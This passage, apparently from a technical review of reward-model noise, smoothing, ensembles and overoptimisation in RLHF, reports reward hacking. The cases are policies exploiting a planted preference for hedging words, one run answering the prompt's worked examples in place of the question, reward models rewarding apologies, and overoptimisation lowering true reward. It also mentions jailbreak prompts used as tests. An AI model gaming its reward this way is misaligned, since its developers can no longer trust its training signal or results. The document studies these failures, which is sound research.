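Viswanathan and colleagues planted an error in reward models to see whether a policy would exploit it. They trained the reward models on two datasets of response pairs. Most pairs contrasted a response that followed an instruction with one that didn't. The rest, 10% of one dataset and 20% of the other, contrasted two equally correct responses, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

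Policies trained on the raw scores got better at following instructions at first, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they ended up hedging constantly. One answered a riddle by naming a casino, "possibly a nightclub", and later in training added "possibly" to most of its clauses. The policy trained on ranks eventually answered "I am a Casino" with a short explanation. It hedged much less, and its task performance held up. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler correction, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

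This is good evidence that ranks can limit the exploitation of an error that is smaller than the real differences in quality. The planted preference for hedging was smaller by design. If hedging had raised the score as much as a correct answer did, hedged responses could have formed their own top group, and the error would have remained in the ranks.

For the broader test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the four ordinary reward models above to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real chat logs. They tried each reward model with a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They then compared ranks with raw scores in every setting on instruction following, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH), for 24 comparisons in total. They counted 10 as better with ranks and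 none as worse.

They count a difference only if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages don't overlap. With three seeds and no real effect, that would happen in about 8% of comparisons, so chance should produce about one improvement and one decline in 24 comparisons. Ten improvements is far more than that, although the comparisons aren't independent because all three tests use the same trained policies.

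The count of zero declines is less reassuring. These are the MATH averages and standard deviations over the three seeds. The model scored 47.2 before this training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, scores | Weak penalty, ranks | Strong penalty, scores | Strong penalty, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
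| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4. In one run, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question, and the figures are consistent with that run scoring near 1 and the other two near 50. This collapse made the standard deviation so large that the ranges overlap, so the comparison doesn't count as a decline. Collapse isn't specific to ranks, since raw scores from ArmoRM led to similar failures, which ranks mostly prevented. Three runs are too few to tell which method collapses more often.

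Many of the gains on MATH also come from avoiding the harm done by training on raw scores. With GRM and the weak penalty, training on raw scores lowered the model's accuracy by almost eight points, while training on ranks lowered it by about one. Ranks helped most where raw scores did harm, and they made little difference with Skywork V1. All of these results come from one base model and one training algorithm. The method also made training about 15% slower.

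### Averaging several reward models

Part of a reward model's error changes when it is retrained, so a developer can reduce that part by averaging the scores of several reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues tried a version that takes less compute, averaging four dropout passes through one model, but it gave no gain. On the Ties set, the mean of discriminative ability and specificity stayed about the same for three models and fell from 69.2 to 63.3 for GRM.

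Separately trained models did better in earlier work. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same data with different seeds. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the true reward and supplied the training labels. In one version, they reversed 25% of those labels at random.

They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give response A a 4 and the fifth gives it a 9, while all five give response B a 4.5. A has the higher average, 5 to 4.5, but B has the higher minimum, 4.5 to 4. B also scores higher, 4.5 to 3, when half the variance is subtracted from the average. Averaging divides one model's error by five, but a policy can still exploit what remains.

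When Coste and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses, all three combinations improved the true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the plain average still overoptimised, meaning that picking from more candidates eventually lowered the true reward. The two cautious combinations avoided this, though in reinforcement learning they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

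The results probably differ because dropout passes share one set of trained weights. Switching off 2% of a network changes its scores slightly but leaves most of its learned errors intact. The two papers also tested different things, since the Ties set involves no optimisation against the scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, found that model size and the choice of starting model had the most effect. If five models all learn the same error from the same labels, such as a preference for long answers, the error remains however they are combined.

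### Smoothing across the steps of a solution

In mathematics, the order of the steps can serve as a covariate. The scores that a process reward model gives to neighbouring steps often have little to do with each other. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, smooth them with *temporal-difference learning*, which trains the score of each step towards the scores of later steps. The target for step $t$ is

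$$v_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\, r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n\, V_{t+n}$$

where $r_t$ is a reward for the step itself, $V_{t+n}$ is the model's current score $n$ steps later, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The method limits the target to between 0 and 1 and trains on it as a soft label. For example, if the next step scores 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step's own reward is zero, the target is 0.72.

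The average mismatch between a score and its one-step target was 0.174 with this method and 0.281 with an ordinary process reward model, so the scores did become smoother. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the method trains the model to reduce this mismatch. Smooth scores can also be wrong where a solution changes abruptly. If step 5 contains the first mistake, the low score after it lowers the target for step 4, even though step 4 was correct.

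Picking the best of several solutions is a better test. The table shows the percentage of the 500 problems in MATH-500 for which the selected solution was correct.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Number to choose from | Ordinary process reward model | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,024 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
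| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | 44.8 | 45.6 |

Smoothing helped in three of the four cases, but the largest gain is only 11 problems. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their method gave the best average after reinforcement learning for all eight language models they trained. Their runs with the method combined the smoothed scores with a *verifiable reward*, which checks the final answer automatically. The runs with an ordinary process reward model used its scores alone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 0.0% with the ordinary process reward model, 23.3% with the verifiable reward alone and 23.8% with the combination, so nearly all of the apparent gain from smoothing came from checking the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination reached 47.6%,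 against 44.9% with the verifiable reward alone, and it worked best when the smoothed scores had a weight of 0.2.

### When smoother scores slow down learning

All smoothing shrinks the differences between scores, and a policy learns from those differences. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores across the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

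$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. The formula doesn't depend on how the responses are ranked, so training can be extremely slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with ArmoRM as the true reward. Five trained reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses in the same order as ArmoRM, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with this sixth model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the five trained models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

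After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only a few reward models, including one built to have low variance. Accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues note that with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall.

If clustering puts all eight responses to a prompt in one group, they have the same rank, and the reward gives GRPO no training signal on that prompt. *ReDit* (2025) deals with a similar problem, in rewards that take only a few values, by adding random noise to the rewards. The paper reports faster early learning and better test results on GSM8K. The added noise is unrelated to the response, so a policy can't learn to exploit it, and the result doesn't contradict the case for removing a reward model's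 errors.

Viswanathan and colleagues respond to the argument about variance by saying that its source matters more than its size. A policy learns something useful from variance between good and bad responses, but it learns the reward model's errors from variance between equally good ones. In the ArmoRM scores for the eight Wimbledon answers, 82% of the variance lies between equally good answers. A policy could learn quickly from those scores, but much of what it learned would be a preference for singles champions.

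The same reasoning applies to a fitted trend. In the ten-level example, the raw averages have a variance of 0.59, the fitted values 0.30 and the true values 0.39. Fitting the curve removed about half the variance, but most of that was noise. By Razin and colleagues' formula, halving the variance raises the minimum training time by only about 26%.

The reply is right about what a developer should want to remove, but the developer has to know which responses are equally good, and clustering means inferring this from the scores. Djokovic and Cabal both won a title, but Skywork V1 scored Djokovic 14 points higher. No grouping of nearby scores would treat them as equal without also merging Cabal with Sock, who did not win a title. Before training, a developer can at least cluster a sample of batches and count how many form a single group. If many do, $\Delta$ is probably too large, unless the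 responses in those batches are equally good.

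## How the trend assumption fails

Fitting a trend assumes that quality changes gradually with the covariate, and in the same way for every prompt and rater group, across the whole range of answers the trained model will produce. When one of these assumptions fails, the curve replaces random errors with systematic ones, which a model can learn. The lack-of-fit test detects only some of these failures.

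### Sudden changes in quality

Suppose the true quality of the ten household-device answers is 5 up to level 7 and 2 from level 8, because the longest answers include a wrong step. A quadratic fitted to these true values, without any noise, gives:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
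| Fitted value | 4.86 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.15 | 4.93 | 4.55 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 2.45 | 1.43 |

The fit reduces the 3-point drop between levels 7 and 8 to 0.7 points. The mean squared misfit is 0.35, above the limit of 0.25 that the break-even rule gives for four ratings per level. With noise included, the fitted values have a mean squared error of 0.46, compared with 0.36 for the raw averages.

The lack-of-fit statistic averages 16.8 in this case, above the 5% limit of 14.1, but it varies so much that it stays below the limit about 40% of the time. With eight ratings per level, the test would miss the drop only about 7% of the time.

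The residuals average +1.0 at level 7 and −1.3 at level 8. Large neighbouring residuals with opposite signs suggest a jump, so the developer should read the answers at those levels. Better still, the developer can check all the answers for errors before looking at the ratings, then add one parameter to the curve that shifts the predicted rating of every answer containing the wrong step. Comparing the curves with and without this parameter detects the drop about 88% of the time with the same forty ratings. If the developer instead tries a jump at every level and keeps the best fit, the usual threshold for one extra parameter is too low.

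A curve that is flat on both sides of the drop has two parameters and no misfit here, so its mean squared error is only 0.07. Partial pooling doesn't require finding the drop, but it helps less. With equal weights on the raw and fitted values, the error is 0.26, and the level-8 answer still gets a label about 0.65 points too high.

Jumps in quality may be common. The theory that Viswanathan and colleagues use to justify grouping scores assumes that each prompt has a limited number of quality levels. They argue that people can perceive only so many differences between responses, and that there are best and worst possible responses. This assumption is plausible for questions with right and wrong answers, where one more sentence can make an answer wrong, but less obviously so for style or clarity. If correctness and detail both matter, the developer should record them as separate covariates.

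### Trends that differ between prompts

Giving each prompt its own height accounts for prompts that are harder overall, but it doesn't help when the trend differs from prompt to prompt. In this invented example, people want a short answer to a quick question, such as what a warning light means, and a long answer when they ask for instructions.

| Average rating | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
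| Quick questions | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Requests for instructions | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pooled, equal numbers of each | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pooled, three requests per quick question | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 |

With equal numbers of quick questions and requests for instructions, the trend vanishes, and the developer might conclude that detail doesn't matter. With three requests for instructions per quick question, the pooled trend rises, so training on it would teach the model to give long answers to quick questions. The curve has the right direction for three-quarters of the prompts, so overall accuracy can look good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model with high accuracy on held-out preferences can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

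Something similar happens in HH-RLHF, where raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both the more helpful response and the more harmful one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

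| Training data | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise, because it never sees which question the raters were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*. To detect it, they train a reward model that predicts a mean score $\hat\mu(a)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$ for each response $a$, and calculate

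$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\hat\mu(a)] + \text{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. Random noise also lowers $r^2$, so a single low value is hard to interpret. A sharp fall when two datasets are combined is better evidence that they follow different rules.

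With a simple curve, the developer can fit a separate slope for each kind of prompt and compare the slopes. For one prompt with answers at levels 2, 5 and 8 and four ratings of each, the 95% margin on the slope is about 0.28 points per level, slightly smaller than the size of the true slopes in the table (−0.33 and +0.33). Peculiarities of individual answers also affect the slope, so the developer needs several prompts of each kind.

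If the slopes differ between prompts, the developer can partially pool them towards the overall slope. As with labels, the best weight on a prompt's own slope is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes and $s^2$ is the error variance of the prompt's estimated slope. In the example with equal numbers of each kind, $\tau^2$ is 0.11. With four ratings per answer, $s^2$ is 0.02 and the weight is 0.85. With one rating per answer, $s^2$ is 0.08 and the weight falls to 0.58.

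### Errors that depend on the item

A curve can also follow changes in how accurate the raters are. This can distort the trend even if their mistakes favour neither response. If $p$ is the true chance that people prefer response A and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the recorded choice is reversed, then A wins in the data with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the more detailed response should win 90% of the time, whether both responses are short or both are long. Raters read short pairs carefully and reverse 5% of them, but they skim long pairs and reverse 40%. The more detailed response then wins 86% of the short pairs and 58% of the long ones. The Bradley-Terry model converts these rates to score gaps of 1.8 and 0.3 points, but the true gap is 2.2 in both cases. The fitted curve flattens among long answers, as if extra detail had stopped helping.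 If raters' attention declines gradually with length, the curve fits the ratings well and a lack-of-fit test does not detect the error.

In this example, two raters do agree less often on long pairs (51%) than on short ones (76%). This doesn't prove that they made more mistakes on the long pairs, since the two answers in a long pair might be about equally good. The developer can give other raters more time to judge a sample of the long pairs. If those raters agree much more often, skimming is the likelier cause.

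In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic regression predicts it from the responses' lengths, how probable the policy finds them, and the reward that DPO assigns to them. The method alternates between updating this regression and training the policy with the loss

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon\,(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

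where $p_\theta$ is the policy's own probability for the recorded choice. If that probability is only 5%, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95 in training. The new loss gives it 0.45 when the estimated flip rate is 5%, and 0.06 when it is 30%. If the estimated flip rate is above 50%, training favours the response that lost.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues deliberately reversed some labels. They computed a flip probability for each pair with a randomly chosen formula based on the same kinds of features, then reversed the labels of pairs with a probability above 0.8. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on clean UltraFeedback test pairs.

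| Share of training labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| DPO with uniform label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| DPO corrected for a fixed flip rate | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| DPO with a flip rate for each pair | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

With 40% of the labels reversed, the methods that treat every pair alike did little or no better than guessing (50%), while the method with a separate flip rate for each pair still reached 70.8%. However, the reversals followed a predictable rule of the same mathematical form as the regression, so the method could learn which labels to flip back. Xu and colleagues made this somewhat harder by giving the regression only the length features, but real mistakes are probably much less predictable than these reversals.

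The answers themselves improved less consistently. With 40% of labels reversed, Pythia-1B's answers beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time after training with the new method and 64.4% after ordinary DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was larger, at 68.5% against 56.1%. On the original UltraFeedback labels, the method raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by almost five points but left its win rate unchanged.

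A more basic difficulty is that a recorded win rate of 58% could mean a true preference of 90% with many mistakes or a true preference of 58% with none. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression quickly finds the right flip rates, but only if the preference probabilities are already correct. In practice, the method estimates both from the same labels.

The developer can avoid this problem by estimating the flip rate in each length range from careful relabelling, then applying loss correction with that rate. This would recover the true 90% for the long pairs. But at a flip rate of 40%, correction adds so much variance that giving raters more time for long answers may be cheaper.

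### Disagreement between groups of raters

Suppose two of the four raters are technicians who want a brief reminder. They rate levels 2 to 4 at 6 and every other level at 3. The other two are beginners who want full instructions, and they rate levels 7 to 9 at 6 and every other level at 3. Apart from noise, the average rating is 4.5 at those six levels and 3 at levels 1, 5, 6 and 10. A parabola fitted to these averages peaks between levels 5 and 6, where neither group is satisfied.

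The disagreement also hides the poor fit, because the formula for estimating noise treats the differences between technicians and beginners as random error. At the six disputed levels, each of the 24 ratings is 1.5 points from its level's average, which adds 54 to the sum of squares. The formula divides by (10 − 1)(4 − 1), or 27, so the estimated variance of a single rating rises by 2.0, from 1.44 to about 3.4. This lowers the lack-of-fit statistic from around 21, where the parabola would fail the test, to typically around 9, where it passes.

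The split is easier to see in individual ratings. Ratings of one answer form two clusters instead of scattering around the average, and the same people group together from one answer to the next. The developer can check this only if the dataset keeps each person's ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2 originally contained only mean scores and later included the individual annotations. It argues that differences between raters often reflect their values and shouldn't be treated as errors.

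Individual ratings still don't show whether each rater would have accepted another answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which more than one rating is reasonable. If ten people have to say whether a comment is toxic, a five-five split could mean that two groups firmly disagree, or that all ten find both answers reasonable and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't separate such cases unless the options cover every combination, for example by including "both are reasonable". They suggest letting raters mark every rating they find acceptable.

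This affects tests of automatic judges, which are language models that rate responses in place of people. Developers usually compare a judge's ratings with a single combined human rating for each item. The final version of the paper, which covers nine language models and 11 rating tasks, finds that this practice can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings per item.

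If the developer needs a single score for everyone, the label format affects how training combines the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on ratings learns the average rating. Training on pairwise choices instead ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response is chosen over another, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by average rating.

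Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Users gain 1.2 points on average, so a model trained on ratings would include the information. But 80% of users would choose the response without it, so a model trained on choices would leave it out.

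Combining ratings and choices in one curve can create a false jump. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a response at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters value it at twice its number and half at zero. The average value rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and doesn't show the disagreement. By their formula, the Borda count rises to 0.9 as the response number approaches 0.8, then drops to about 0.45.

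There is a good case for averaging ratings, because an average reflects how much people care and statisticians understand its behaviour well. Under mild conditions, average ratings also produce the same ranking as choices if the differences between raters have the same distribution for every response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* acknowledges that some situations, such as a court ruling, require a single decision. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also exaggerate to move an average, and Borda count similarly gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences.

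A more cautious option is to rank responses by the low end of each one's predicted score distribution. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, one reward model scored the harmful response higher on 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, two points lower. This method suits cases where a bad response does much more harm than a mediocre one.

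Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a reward model reflects how many people would prefer each response. For each pair of responses, three annotators estimated how ten people would vote. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer but only 0.57 for prompts with several. The researchers then had a language model judge each training pair ten times and required a larger score gap where those judgements agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for the others. The test had only 150 examples, and a language model's repeated judgements may not vary the way people's do.

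When the developer knows each rater's group, fitting a separate curve to each group is simpler. The developer can then state in each training prompt whether the reader is a technician or a beginner, so the model can learn a different level of detail for each.

### Few labels where training leads

Even a curve that fits every label well can be wrong outside the range of the data. Suppose quality follows the original curve, which peaks at level 6, but the developer has ratings only for levels 1 to 5. A straight line fits the true values at those levels with a root-mean-square error of 0.13 points. At level 10 it predicts 7.5, which is above the top of the scale, while the true value is 3.7. A policy rewarded by this line keeps adding detail past level 6, even though its answers get worse.

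Subtracting a margin of error doesn't solve the problem. With four ratings per level, the line minus two standard errors is 4.2 at level 5 and 4.8 at level 10, so training still pushes the policy toward level 10. The standard error accounts for noise in the ratings, but not for the possibility that the true trend isn't a straight line. Taking the lowest of several scores, one of the methods that Coste and colleagues tested for reward models, has a similar limit, because five lines fitted to levels 1 to 5 would usually all keep rising beyond level 5.

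Reward models extrapolate in less obvious ways because they respond to many features at once. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses with apologies. Once a policy starts producing such responses more often than they occurred in the training data, there are few labels to correct the reward model.

The result can be overoptimisation, in which further training lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring small changes in human preferences would have taken a very large number of labels, so, like Coste and colleagues after them, they had a larger "gold" reward model stand in for people. They then measured how optimising against smaller reward models affected the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in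 gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as large. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training.

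DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fit GPT-4-judged win rates for DPO and similar methods. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Adding a length correction didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so correcting one known trend doesn't make further optimisation safe.

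More labels help surprisingly slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$. Ignoring constants, the gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about any other response. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many random draws is about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons therefore raises this limit by only about 40%. The divergence the data can support also grows with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it.

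Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score across amounts of data. When noise changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted equally well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train policies, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

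Fitting a trend assumes that independence does not hold, because it uses labels at some levels to predict quality at others. If the trend is real, the developer can do better than this limit suggests, but if it isn't, training moves the policy towards answers that score highly only because of the fitted curve.

The developer can often detect this early by comparing the policy's outputs with the labelled data. The most direct warning is a growing share of answers more detailed than any that were rated. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends monitoring the policy's divergence from the reference model, accuracy on held-out preferences, whether the reward model's predicted probabilities match actual choices, and examples with extreme rewards. Held-out accuracy can remain high if the held-out pairs come from the original data, because they don't include the policy's new answers.

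One remedy is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a labelled response more weight if the current policy produces it more often than the original policy did. Retraining the reward model this way after every few policy updates gave significantly better results than the baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot tests. The same weights could be used to refit a trend, but the fit would be noisier. Suppose long answers are 1% of 1,000 labelled answers but 20% of the policy's current output. Each long answer gets a weight of 20, and the 1,000 labels are only about as informative as 215 equally weighted ones.

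Reweighting can't help at levels with no labels. At those levels, the developer has to either stop the policy from going further or collect new ratings of its current answers and refit the curve. In the example, the line predicts 6.5 at level 8, where the true value is 4.7. Rating a few answers at that level would reveal the error before the policy reached level 10.

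## Testing whether smoothing improves the trained model

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better policy, so the developer has to compare trained models as well as labels. The network may average out the noise on its own, and a policy's behaviour depends on the kind of error left in the labels as well as its size. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checkers and found several cases where a checker's accuracy didn't match the quality of the policy it trained. In one study, a new answer checker was far more accurate than a standard one, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another, a checklist judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies.

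### Four versions of the training data

Suppose the developer has 1,000 answers with four ratings each, and a single rating has a variance of 1.44. Ratings cost $2 each. Measuring the noise, choosing a curve and checking it against experts costs $4,000, which would otherwise buy two more ratings per answer. If the curve's root-mean-square misfit is 0.5 points, the four versions to compare are:

| Labels used for training | Ratings per answer | Mean squared error of the labels |
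|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 4 | 0.36 |
| Fitted values | 4 | 0.25 |
| Partially pooled labels | 4 | 0.15 |
| Raw averages with extra ratings | 6 | 0.24 |

In the last version, which matters most, the fitted values are clearly more accurate than the raw averages, but spending the same money on more ratings improves accuracy slightly more and requires no assumption about the trend. Only partial pooling justifies its cost, and only if the more accurate labels also produce a better policy.

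Every version should use the same prompts, answers, starting model and number of training steps. Differences in reward scale can also distort the comparison. In the ten-level example, the standard deviation of the fitted values is 0.71 times that of the raw averages. If training penalises drift from the starting model, shrinking every reward by that factor has the same effect as raising the penalty by 40%. The policy trained on fitted values would then change less, whether or not its labels were better. The developer can avoid this by rescaling the rewards to the same spread or by tuning the penalty for each version with the same number of trials.

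New raters should then compare the policies' answers to new prompts, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote which answer. Reward-model scores can't be used for this comparison, because training raised them directly. The new raters may also prefer longer answers, as the old raters did, so the developer needs expert judgements or a measured outcome for a subset of the answers.

### Sample size

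If two policies are equally good, each should win 50% of comparisons. To detect a true win rate of $p$ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding the difference) at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

independent comparisons. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

| True win rate | 51% | 52% | 53% | 55% | 60% |
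|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons needed | 19,600 | 4,900 | 2,200 | 780 | 200 |

These figures refer to the win rate the raters record. If careful judges would prefer the smoothed policy 53% of the time but the raters reverse 20% of choices, the recorded win rate is 51.8%, and the developer needs about 6,000 comparisons.

Several judgements of the same pair of answers aren't independent. With five judgements per pair and a correlation of 0.3 between them, 2,200 judgements are only as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Using more prompts is usually better than collecting more judgements per pair.

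Results also vary between training runs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used deliberately corrupted rewards to train models to write code. The main model's final score had a standard deviation across seeds of 1.3 points with clean rewards and 1.9 with 10% noise. If the win rate of a smoothed policy over a raw one has a standard deviation of 2 points across pairs of training runs, three pairs can't give 80% power to detect a 53% win rate, however many comparisons are made. Five pairs would need about 7,200 comparisons in total, and ten pairs about 3,300. Judging a single pair of policies 2,200 times shows which of the two is better, but not whether smoothing helps.

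### Results that should end the use of smoothing

Before training, the developer should choose the smallest worthwhile gain. If that is a 53% win rate, 2,200 comparisons give a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, not counting variation between runs. A smoothed policy that wins 50% of comparisons against the version with extra ratings is very unlikely to have a worthwhile advantage, and the developer should buy ratings instead. A result of 51.5% is inconclusive because the interval runs from 49.4% to 53.6%, so raw labels are the safer default.

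If the partially pooled labels produce a better policy than the fitted values, the residuals probably contain real information, and the developer should stop using fitted values alone. If smoothing improves results overall but worsens them on quick questions, it shouldn't be used for those. The developer should also stop if ordinary raters prefer the smoothed policy but experts prefer the raw one or it does better on measured outcomes, because the curve has probably reproduced a bias the raters share. A shift towards answers longer than any in the rated data is another reason to stop, even if the win rate still looks good.

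### How much label noise hurts

Experiments that deliberately add noise suggest how much a developer could gain by removing it. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth, using it to generate the preferences, which they then corrupted, and to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's. They ran each setting with 5 to 10 seeds.

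When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's headline figure of 30 points therefore applies only close to 50% noise, where the labels contain almost no information. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time.

The agreement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic imply flip rates of 16% to 25%, which are on the less steep part of this curve. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that if smoothing cut the flip rate from 25% to 20%, the win rate against the starting model would rise by less than about 5 points. Their model was small and old by current standards, so this is only a rough guide.

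They also tried discarding uncertain pairs by keeping only those with a confidence above 0.8. This removed more than half the data but improved the results when noise mainly affected close pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped purely at random. The confidence estimates came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so the method will probably help less in practice.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) studied reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. They randomly rewarded some wrong answers (false positives) and withheld the reward from some correct ones (false negatives). The table shows the final accuracy with and without a version of loss correction.

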